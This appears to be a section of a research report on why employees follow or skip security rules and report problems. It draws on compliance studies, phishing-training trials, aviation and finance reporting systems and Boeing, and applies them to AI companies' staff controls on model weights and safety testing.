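The figures below come from a smaller analysis of 25 studies by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017), which has the same title. The order of the factors may be somewhat different in the larger analysis, which covers nearly four times as many papers. Each figure measures how closely a factor goes with compliance. Zero means no relation, anything above 0.5 counts as large, and a minus sign means the factor goes with less compliance. The last two columns separate studies of a company's whole security policy from studies of a single rule, such as updating anti-virus software. A dash means there were too few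 studies to split.

| Factor | All studies | Whole policy | Single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking well of compliance (attitude) | 0.57 | – | – |
| Thinking compliance morally right | 0.54 | – | – |
| Believing that people who matter expect it | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Top managers' commitment to security | 0.47 | – | – |
| Chance of detection | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Believing that the measure works | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
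| Effort of complying | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rewards | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.15 |

Across all studies, attitudes and norms matter most, the chance of detection matters a fair amount, and the severity of the punishment hardly matters. This fits the result from the restaurants, where theft fell when detection became more likely and penalties did not change. Cram and colleagues note that managers have the least influence over the strongest factors, and suggest that companies might screen applicants for those factors.

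The last column is more relevant to something like access to model weights. For a single rule, other people's expectations matter much less. The best predictor is whether employees think the measure works, followed by the effort it takes. A researcher who believes that the second approver approves everything has little reason to wait for one. These findings are tentative because each column rests on a handful of studies, but they suggest that a company should explain what each access step is supposed to prevent.

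All of these figures have a serious weakness. Of the 25 studies, 21 measured what people intended to do. Five measured "actual" compliance (one study did both), but only by asking people whether they complied. As Duke's surveys on reporting cheaters showed, the gap between intention and behavior can be enormous. Attitude may also top the table partly because "complying is good" and "I intend to comply" are nearly the same answer. The analysis also left out studies of deliberate computer abuse, so it has little bearing on an insider who wants to steal the weights.

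### The excuses people use

Most people who break a security rule don't think of themselves as dishonest. Criminologists use the term "neutralization" for the excuses that let people break a rule without feeling guilty. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, brought the idea into computer security research. They asked 54 Finnish security experts which violations were most common and based three short stories on the answers. In one, a manager called Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so he can work while traveling. He knows the company recently reprimanded someone for the same thing. Employees rated how likely they would be to do what Pekka did and how much they agreed with six kinds of excuse.

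| Excuse | What it amounts to | Correlation with intention to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalties | It gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | There was a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| The ledger | My good work makes up for it | 0.55 |
| No injury | Nobody gets hurt | 0.53 |
| Condemning the rule-makers | The rule is unreasonable or takes too long | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | I wasn't sure what the policy was | 0.34 |

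Siponen and Vance found that excuses predicted employees' intentions to break security rules much better than penalties did. These intentions had a correlation of −0.28 with formal penalties and −0.30 with informal ones, such as losing colleagues' respect.

An excuse probably weakens deterrence by lowering both the employee's own reluctance to break the rule and the penalty they expect. Someone who thinks that anyone would have done the same expects colleagues not to mind and the boss to be lenient. This can happen even if the company's rules and its chance of detecting a breach stay the same.

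Some of the correlation comes from how the researchers wrote the stories. Pekka expects to save his company time and money, so a respondent who would break the rule as he did will naturally agree that getting the job done is a good reason to break it. People may also decide to break a rule first and find the excuse afterward.

Excuses mattered less in a later study. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, surveyed 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries, using new stories. Once they took moral beliefs, shame and excuses into account, neither formal nor informal penalties had a significant effect on intentions to break the rules. Excuses raised those intentions (0.20), but the belief that the act was wrong lowered them by more than twice as much (−0.47). Perhaps an eighth of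 the staff who saw the invitation replied, and people who volunteer for a company security survey are probably more conscientious than average.

The excuse about higher loyalties should worry AI companies most. Someone who believes the company's success makes the world safer can justify skipping a step as serving safety, and someone who has given up weekends to safety work can feel they have earned an exception. Leaders can also supply the excuse. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, an engineer could easily use the same reasoning to skip a test that threatens to delay a launch.

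### The compliance budget

The excuse that a rule takes too long is sometimes fair. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Much depended on the burdens and benefits to the employee personally. The paper compares employees' willingness to comply to a budget. They put up with the effort of security up to some threshold, and beyond it their compliance falls. A company should therefore reserve that effort for the rules that matter most.

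Suppose a researcher has to finish a test for dangerous capabilities by Friday, and each session with the model's weights involves four steps. She signs in with a security key (2 minutes), writes down a reason (3 minutes), waits for a colleague to approve it (25 minutes), and sends her results through a check before they leave the secure system (10 minutes). In a normal week she needs three sessions, so the steps take two hours, and she doesn't mind. In the week of the deadline she needs three sessions a day, so the steps would take ten hours. If she is willing to put up with five hours, she reaches that limit during her eighth session, on Wednesday.

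After that, she looks for ways to save time. The approval takes longest, so she leaves a session open overnight or borrows a colleague's. The step she skips is probably also the one that does most to stop a thief. She may care a great deal about safety, and she may have followed every rule on Monday. In the deterrence calculation, the penalty and the chance of detection have stayed the same all week, but the gain from the shortcut has grown.

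This view also shows which fixes are worth making. If the company stops requiring a written reason, she saves 45 minutes over the week but still runs out. If it puts an approver on duty who answers within five minutes, each session takes 20 minutes and the week's total is five hours, which she can accept.

The budget is only a metaphor, and 17 interviews cannot show where the threshold lies, or even that there is one. People might instead weigh each rule separately. A new expenses form would make researchers more careless with model weights if they have a single budget, but not if they weigh each rule separately. A company could test this by introducing the form in some teams first and comparing their access logs with the other teams'. The hospital staff who washed their hands less as a long shift wore on fit the idea of a budget, though they may simply have been tired.

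Larger interview studies agree on the main issue. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, stresses the conflict staff see between security and productive work. It argues that bans and punishments do not suit companies whose staff must collaborate, share and show initiative, which is a fair description of an AI laboratory.

### Does training help?

Most companies respond to careless behavior with training, and the kind researchers have tested best is phishing training. A company sends its staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The idea is that people learn most right after a mistake.

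*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month. In four groups, people who clicked saw training that was either general or about that email, and either a plain page or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message.

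The trained groups clicked on the fake phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The hospital system also required a general security course every year, but people who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

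A 1.7-point drop in the click rate gives little protection. Suppose an attacker sends a convincing email to 20 people who can open a company's model weights. If training lowers each person's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks falls only from 88% to 82%.

One reason for the small effect is that few staff read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who saw one and left. But they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful.

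In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of a phishing exercise is effective. In a randomized trial, they sent three fake phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who fell for one saw the usual training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got no follow-up.

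Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 10 of the 127 in the control group entered login details all three times, compared with 1 of the 151 who saw the training page and 2 of the 136 who got the warning. The warning prevented repeated clicks better than the training page did. Promising people a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email did not help.

Lain and colleagues conclude that phishing exercises work by reminding people of the threat, and that the training content adds little. This is plausible, since few people read the training. But the warning was also a mild penalty, sent to the boss, for a mistake the company was certain to detect. No group got a reminder without either training or a threat of consequences, so some of the effect may come from deterrence or embarrassment.

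*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that neither lectures nor interactive exercises significantly changed how often 12,511 employees of a financial technology company clicked on fake phishing emails or reported them. The untrained group had only 462 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the one at the hospital system, so the two results are compatible.

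Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 2026) suggest that phishing exercises can backfire. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns and estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking the next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences emboldens people. Everybody who clicked saw a training page, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. They also found that the effect largely disappeared when the page explained how the email had exploited people's emotions or urged them to report such emails.

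Clicking on a phishing email is a mistake, so these trials provide little evidence about whether training can change the mind of someone who skips a test on purpose. They are more relevant to the annual security course. An AI company that needs such a course to satisfy a regulator should not count it as protection.

### Making the safe action the easy one

If employees keep making mistakes despite training, and lose patience with security rules even when they care about security, the company can change the task instead. Ho and colleagues think that an organization with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. One is a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity only to the genuine website. If an employee then falls for a phishing email and enters a password, the thief can't log in with the password alone.

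This approach has two versions. In the milder one, the company makes the safe action the easiest one to take. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) describes a model of behavior change promoted by Britain's Behavioural Insights Team. If security is the default, and acting insecurely takes more time or effort, people are much more likely to act securely. In the researcher's case, the company could have the system fill in her reason from the project she is working on, and close idle sessions after half an hour so that she gains little by leaving one open.

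In the stronger version, the safe action is the only one possible. The system does not open the weights without a second approval, and the secure environment has no way to copy them out. Some safety tests could work the same way. Software could run each evaluation at the strongest settings and record those settings in the report, so an engineer could not run a weak test and file it as complete. These controls would not depend on staff reporting colleagues or expecting to be penalized.

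The case for this approach is partly an inference, because the phishing trials show that training achieves little but none compared it with a technical measure. Controls that get in the way can also push people toward riskier workarounds. In another of Siponen and Vance's stories, an employee on a business trip shares his password because a co-worker needs a file from his computer. Making the computer harder to unlock would not remove the need for the file, so a company has to provide a quick, legitimate route for urgent cases, and someone has to decide what counts as urgent.

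Leaders pose a different problem because they can order staff to switch a control off. A control constrains leaders only if no single person can disable it. The later section on AI companies' own controls covers how far they have adopted this safeguard.

The approach works least well where a rule calls for judgment. Software can block a model's release until someone has filed a test report, but it cannot make that person curious about an odd result. It also cannot easily decide whether a change to a model is large enough to need new tests, whether an alarm is false, or whether a colleague's explanation is good enough. If the company turns these questions into compulsory boxes on a form, staff can fill them in without thinking about the answers. Ho and colleagues saw something similar with compulsory courses, which people can complete without paying attention.

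Staff may also come to assume that whatever the system allows is safe. Some of the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed thought the training page meant that the company's IT department had just blocked a real attack, and some had become overconfident. Similarly, an engineer used to software that catches every wrong setting might stop asking whether the test itself is any good.

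## Reporting systems in aviation and finance

When software can't catch a problem, a company depends on somebody noticing it and being willing to report it. College students who saw cheating mostly kept quiet, but aviation has done much better at getting people to report problems. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send more than 10,000 reports a month to one confidential system, and many of the mistakes they describe are their own. Finance has relied more on company hotlines and cash awards.

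### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, recounts that that airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

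The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such warnings. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, and it recognized that this would make people less likely to trust the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So the FAA pays NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The program opened in April 1976.

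The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the reporting procedure. Anyone can file a report, online or by post. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for identities or use the reports to punish anyone.

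The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller, it may still find that the person broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
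- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude by honest mistake has little reason to stay silent, because a report removes the penalty if the FAA already knows and keeps the pilot anonymous if it doesn't. But this incentive depends on enforcement, since a pilot who expects no penalty gains nothing from a waiver.

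NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026. Of the 8,846 it received that February, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 and mechanics only 260. Pilots may be more familiar with the form, but the FAA is also less likely to learn of a mechanic's mistake in another way, so mechanics have less to gain from the waiver of penalties. NASA sent out 36 safety alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. It concedes that nobody can count the accidents that reports have prevented, so the case for the system rests on its volume and on specific changes it contributed to, such as the 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments.

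### Just culture and the objection to it

The principle behind the waiver is called just culture. An organization with a just culture does not punish honest mistakes that people report, but it still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. Since threats do little to prevent slips, punishing people who report them mainly teaches others to hide theirs.

Suppose engineers at an AI company forget a required retest 100 times in a year. If the company punishes them, its own checks might find five cases and two engineers might report themselves. If it promises not to punish them, perhaps 60 report themselves. The company gives up the chance to discipline a few forgetful people and learns about more than 50 additional missed retests, probably enough to see that its reminders don't work. These numbers are invented, but the trade is worthwhile unless the promise makes people much more careless.

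Forgiving pilots who report their mistakes can be unfair. A pilot who files in time keeps flying, while another who made the same mistake but didn't know about the form may not. People who expect forgiveness may also take less care. And although the FAA treats filing as a sign of a "constructive attitude", it may only show that the pilot got good legal advice. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer describes recommending the form to anyone who will listen.

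The FAA's conditions address much of this. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, its finding that the pilot broke a rule can stand, so the pilot may have no protection for a second violation within five years. The exclusion of accidents is harder to defend, because luck then determines whether the same mistake is forgiven or punished. The practical justification is that investigators examine accidents anyway, so the FAA has less need to offer protection in exchange for information.

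Most disputes are about what counts as inadvertent. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court held that a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude after misreading the instruments acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to check them does not. This is close to the difference between a slip and a knowing shortcut in safety testing. Protection should cover an engineer who forgot a retest but not one who decided to skip it, because the threat of a penalty can influence that decision. Engineers who took a shortcut will naturally call it a slip, so the company still needs logs to check their accounts.

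### Boeing's reporting channels

On paper, Boeing's safety program adopted the psychologist James Reason's five components of a safety culture, which include a just culture and a "reporting culture". After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review, and the FAA convened an expert panel that held more than 250 interviews and studied seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents.

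The panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Many employees did not know about the company's safety culture program or its purpose, and most of those interviewed had only a weak grasp of just culture and reporting culture. Employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and they doubted that the main one, Speak Up, which Boeing had introduced in 2019, was anonymous. Most preferred to take concerns to their manager, but managers did not consistently enter them into the safety system. People who filed a report often never heard the outcome.

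Employees also had reason to be afraid, because a manager who decided on their pay, promotion and discipline could end up investigating a report from within their own chain of command. Boeing measured its safety training by counting how many people finished it, and product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award for executives.

The panel relied mainly on interviews and rarely gave percentages, so it is hard to tell how widespread the distrust was. The finding about managers is more reliable because it concerns the company's procedures rather than people's feelings about them.

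While the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. The NTSB's accident investigation report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that Boeing workers had opened the plug in the factory and closed it without its four bolts. Nobody had created the record that would have triggered an inspection, and none of the staff said they knew who had opened the plug.

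Better reporting might not have prevented this, because Boeing already knew that workers did not always follow its instructions for removing parts. These compliance problems had been documented for at least ten years, and the company's attempts to fix them had failed.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, most of them addressed to Boeing. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the reporter's direct manager, and reporters can follow the progress of their case. Reports rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024 and had nearly quadrupled by 2025, which Boeing takes as a sign of growing trust.

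Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* suggests that the accident itself may explain part of the rise, and notes that Boeing did not disclose how many reports it received. The timing supports this explanation. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) put the increase at more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same months of 2023, before Boeing could have acted on the panel's findings. However, Boeing had already begun urging staff to use the channel.

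A survey of Boeing employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf is better evidence. An outside company ran it under FAA oversight, and 67% responded in 2024. The share of respondents who said someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed someone responsible for approving planes to sign off on one that did not meet the standards, so Boeing could deliver it on schedule. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing has since paid, but that the payment was not disclosed at the time.

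The regulator has nonetheless become more confident in Boeing's production. In July, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes, after eight months in which FAA and Boeing inspections had similar results. This is stronger evidence of the planes' quality than of whether staff feel safe to speak up. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommended a new independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

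Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in November 2026 that people will keep reporting if they feel heard, respected and "protected". Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) also reported that Boeing had announced a 5% cut to its commercial workforce the day before. The panel had warned that managers could use layoff rankings to retaliate against the employees who act for the FAA, so the cuts will test whether Boeing protects people who report safety concerns.

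### What a rising count means

The number of reports a company receives is the number of breaches multiplied by the share that someone reports. If one company has 100 breaches a year and staff report 5% of them, it receives 5 reports. If another has 40 breaches and staff report half, it receives 20. Judging the companies by their report counts would wrongly favor the first, which has more than twice as many breaches.

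Stubben and Welch (2020) provide the best evidence that high report counts can be a healthy sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, they analyzed nearly two million hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms and found that firms whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. An earlier version of the research, summarized in Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

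In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of their own research, Stubben and Welch (2018) compare a firm whose staff report problems internally to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. The analogy assumes that someone at the table helps. A firm with a good compliance department will probably both advertise its hotline and avoid lawsuits by other means, so the correlation between hotline use and fewer lawsuits may overstate what the hotline itself achieves. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tests hotlines in the laboratory under mild and hesitant punishment, which it describes as the usual case in practice. A company that opens a hotline and then does little about the reports could be worse off than one without a hotline.

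A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* interprets a drop in reports from charter airlines as a sign that safety measures are working, but the foundation plans to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". During the year it had cautioned that employees might be taking part less. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation was the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA were holding steady at about 11,000 a month.

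An AI company could resolve this ambiguity by comparing reports with an independent check. Suppose an audit of access logs finds 50 breaches, and staff had already reported 10 of them. The reporting rate is then about 20%, so if staff reported 30 breaches in all, the true total is probably around 150. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The method assumes that the audit and the staff find breaches independently. If both mostly notice the obvious ones, the true total is higher than the estimate.

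The share of reports that turn out to be true also helps in interpreting a change in the number of reports. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) states that the company's ethics line, which is separate from Speak Up, received 4,624 requests for an investigation in 2025. Of these, 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, and the company substantiated 42%. If the number of reports doubled and that share held steady, staff would be raising more real problems, not just more complaints.

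### Who exposes fraud, and what money does

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such frauds. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

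In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists credit the False Claims Act, which gives people who sue over fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their staff can often use this law. Some of the gap may come from how cases were counted, because any case that began with an employee's lawsuit counted as exposed by an employee. Even so, later court decisions that increased the rewards led to more lawsuits and more settlements, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

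Since 2010 Congress has also required the SEC to pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. Companies objected that staff would skip the internal hotline and go straight to the regulator. Iwasaki (2025) discusses this concern, which has arisen in other countries that have considered such rewards.

Defenders reply that about 80% of award recipients had first reported internally. The SEC's whistleblower office published that figure in its annual reports to Congress in the second half of the 2010s. But it covers only recipients who were current or former employees of the company, and it includes those who had told nobody but understood that their supervisor or the compliance staff already knew.

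The figure therefore shows that most companies in these cases had a chance to act before the SEC did. It doesn't show how many employees now bypass the hotline, because it leaves out tips that earned no award. The rules encourage internal reporting, since if an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats the tip as received on the date of the internal report.

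### Immunity, anonymity and cash

These three inducements suit different people.

| | What it offers | Whom it persuades | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No penalty for the reporter's own mistake | People who made the mistake | Witnesses with nothing to confess gain nothing |
| Anonymity | Protection from retaliation | Witnesses who fear a boss or colleagues | Few people could have known |
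| Cash | Compensation for a damaged career | People with proof of a large violation | No money to recover |

Immunity for people who report mistakes is the cheapest way to encourage reporting, and aviation's experience suggests that it brings in by far the most information about unintentional errors. An AI company could adopt it immediately, but offering it to staff who knowingly skip tests would remove the deterrent they need.

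Anonymity is harder to provide at AI companies, because removing a name hides little in a small evaluation team, while a report about a 737 could come from any of thousands of pilots. Even at Boeing, which had well over 100,000 employees, staff doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. NASA's method would work better for AI if one independent body collected reports from several developers and published only the general lesson. That body could also warn other developers about one developer's near miss, a kind of warning the TWA crew never received.

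Cash rewards suit rare, serious violations. Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act lose about $6,500 a year in income over the long run and can expect a payment of about $140,000, which covers roughly 21 years of that loss. But the SEC pays whistleblowers from the penalties it collects, and a skipped safety test that has not yet harmed anyone or misled investors produces no penalty, so an AI researcher who reported one would take the same career risk for no award.

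## How AI companies train, restrict and audit their own staff

A reporting system helps only after someone has noticed a breach and decided to report it. AI developers also try to prevent breaches by training staff and restricting their access, and a few check afterward whether staff followed the policy. Outsiders know about these measures mainly from the companies' own documents, which describe plans more often than results.

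### Culture on paper

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists some of the Code's examples: leaders set the tone, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, the staff who assess risks have some independence, and people use internal reporting channels and get a proper response. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says developers should let employees challenge decisions and periodically remind them of the whistleblower policy.

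Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026. Incentives are probably the easiest item for a regulator to check, because it can ask how much of an evaluation team's bonus depends on the launch date. A company could meet several of the other items with a memo and a training course.

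*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety commitments of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, marked each company's framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

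Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk, whether the company has practices such as training and safety drills, and whether it encourages staff to speak up.

| Company | Leaders' commitment | Training, drills and similar | Speaking up | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
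| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Even the good scores in the second column are for modest commitments. NVIDIA got the highest score for committing to regular safety drills and to interviews in which engineering teams describe early signs of danger. Anthropic's 50% is for mandatory periodic training in information security, a kind of training that made no measurable difference to phishing at UC San Diego Health. xAI's 50% is partly for a possible staff survey, which would ask employees what they expect to happen in AI but not whether anyone on their team had skipped a test.

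Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored published documents, and that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They point out that xAI, second in the table, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual summary of a model's test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Anthropic's score for leadership rests partly on its public promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that promise nine months after publishing the version they scored. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranks third on culture.

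Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so its three criteria can add at most 2.5 points to a company's overall result. That seems about right for something nobody can observe in a policy document. Asking staff would reveal more, as the surveys of companies' ethics programs did.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said the original had worked as a "forcing function" inside the company (Anthropic, 2026). Because a sufficiently dangerous model could not launch without certain safeguards, it says, staff treated the safeguards as part of the launch and built them faster. Its main example is the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, which doesn't establish how fast the work would have gone otherwise. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on a condition that can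 actually hold up a launch. The rewritten policy relies more on public goals that Anthropic grades itself against and does not treat as binding, which may put less pressure on staff.

### Who can open the weights

Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its policy includes a non-binding description, published in October 2024, of the security controls it was planning for its more dangerous models, many of which were already in place. Under the plan, nobody has permanent high-privilege access to the model weights. To get access, an engineer responds to a prompt on a hardware security device, writes a justification and gets another employee's approval. The access is temporary and comes with the fewest permissions the job requires.

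These are nearly the same steps that made the hypothetical researcher with the Friday deadline lose patience. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would help her more than a faster approver. If such tools covered 12 of her 15 sessions that week, the steps would take her two hours, as in a normal week, instead of ten.

Another planned control is a set of decoys, including fake model weights. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a decoy, so an alarm on one is nearly always worth investigating, unlike the imagined log alarm that was wrong five times out of six. But decoys catch only people who go looking, so they miss an engineer who copies the real weights during an approved session. An experienced insider may also know which files are fake. Decoys are probably most useful against outsiders with stolen passwords.

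Anthropic also described an insider-threat program that would teach employees about the risk and "incentivize risk reporting", though it did not say what the incentive would be. Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders.

Even with the program, Anthropic's security standard does not cover every insider. It at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a government or under its pressure. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It reasoned that few employees were capable of theft. It also argued that the weapons risk it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft.

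That reasoning works if the thief sells the weights to a single buyer. It is weaker if the thief or the buyer posts them online, because then one theft gives everyone an unguarded model. The policy's changelog gives a justification for the change, so Stelling and colleagues were unfair to criticize it for lacking one. Their point about timing is stronger, because Anthropic made the change a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet the standard.

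In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but adds no promise to stop sophisticated insiders at this level. It addresses them only for the point where AI can automate AI research, when it plans "eyes on everything" logging of development work.

In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have the logging in place by January 1, 2027. That leaves little time, since the company says AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It hopes to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July. It has also built prototype environments to find out how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. Measuring that loss before imposing such security on researchers is sensible, because the size of the loss largely determines how many of them will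 look for a way around the controls.

Comparisons with other developers are rougher. Stelling and colleagues scored how precisely each company defined its measures against theft, without separating theft by staff from theft by outsiders. Amazon scored 90% and Microsoft 75%, perhaps because both have long protected other companies' data in their cloud businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 50%, Google DeepMind 25%, Meta 10% and xAI 0%.

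### Three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its first year under its own policy and published four places where it had fallen short.

| What fell short | Anthropic's explanation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit | The extra time produced better tests | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
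| Staff replaced the placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without amending the policy | The new tests were stronger, and the policy was ambiguous | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts | An internal report disclosed the gaps, and a serious underestimate was unlikely | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence | Replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

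The third shortfall looks the most serious because a test that leaves out basic techniques may miss a dangerous ability altogether, whereas one run three days late still shows what the model can do. Anthropic changed its policy in response to the other three shortfalls, but responded to this one only by changing its practice.

Anthropic's change from a three-month to a six-month interval can be read as an honest repair of a bad rule. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had been making the tests worse, and it disclosed a lapse that outsiders were unlikely to discover. It also kept a rule that calls for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, however little time has passed. Stelling and colleagues later gave the six-month rule 100% for evaluation frequency, the only full score on that criterion. Google DeepMind had replaced its fixed interval with a promise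 of "regular" evaluations, which is almost impossible to break.

On the other reading, Anthropic broke a rule and then loosened it. A three-day delay might justify a week's grace, but hardly doubling the interval. The explanations also resemble the excuses that Siponen and Vance collected from office workers: the rule was unreasonable, the breach served a higher purpose and nobody was hurt. Anthropic also wrote the rule itself and judged how much the breach mattered.

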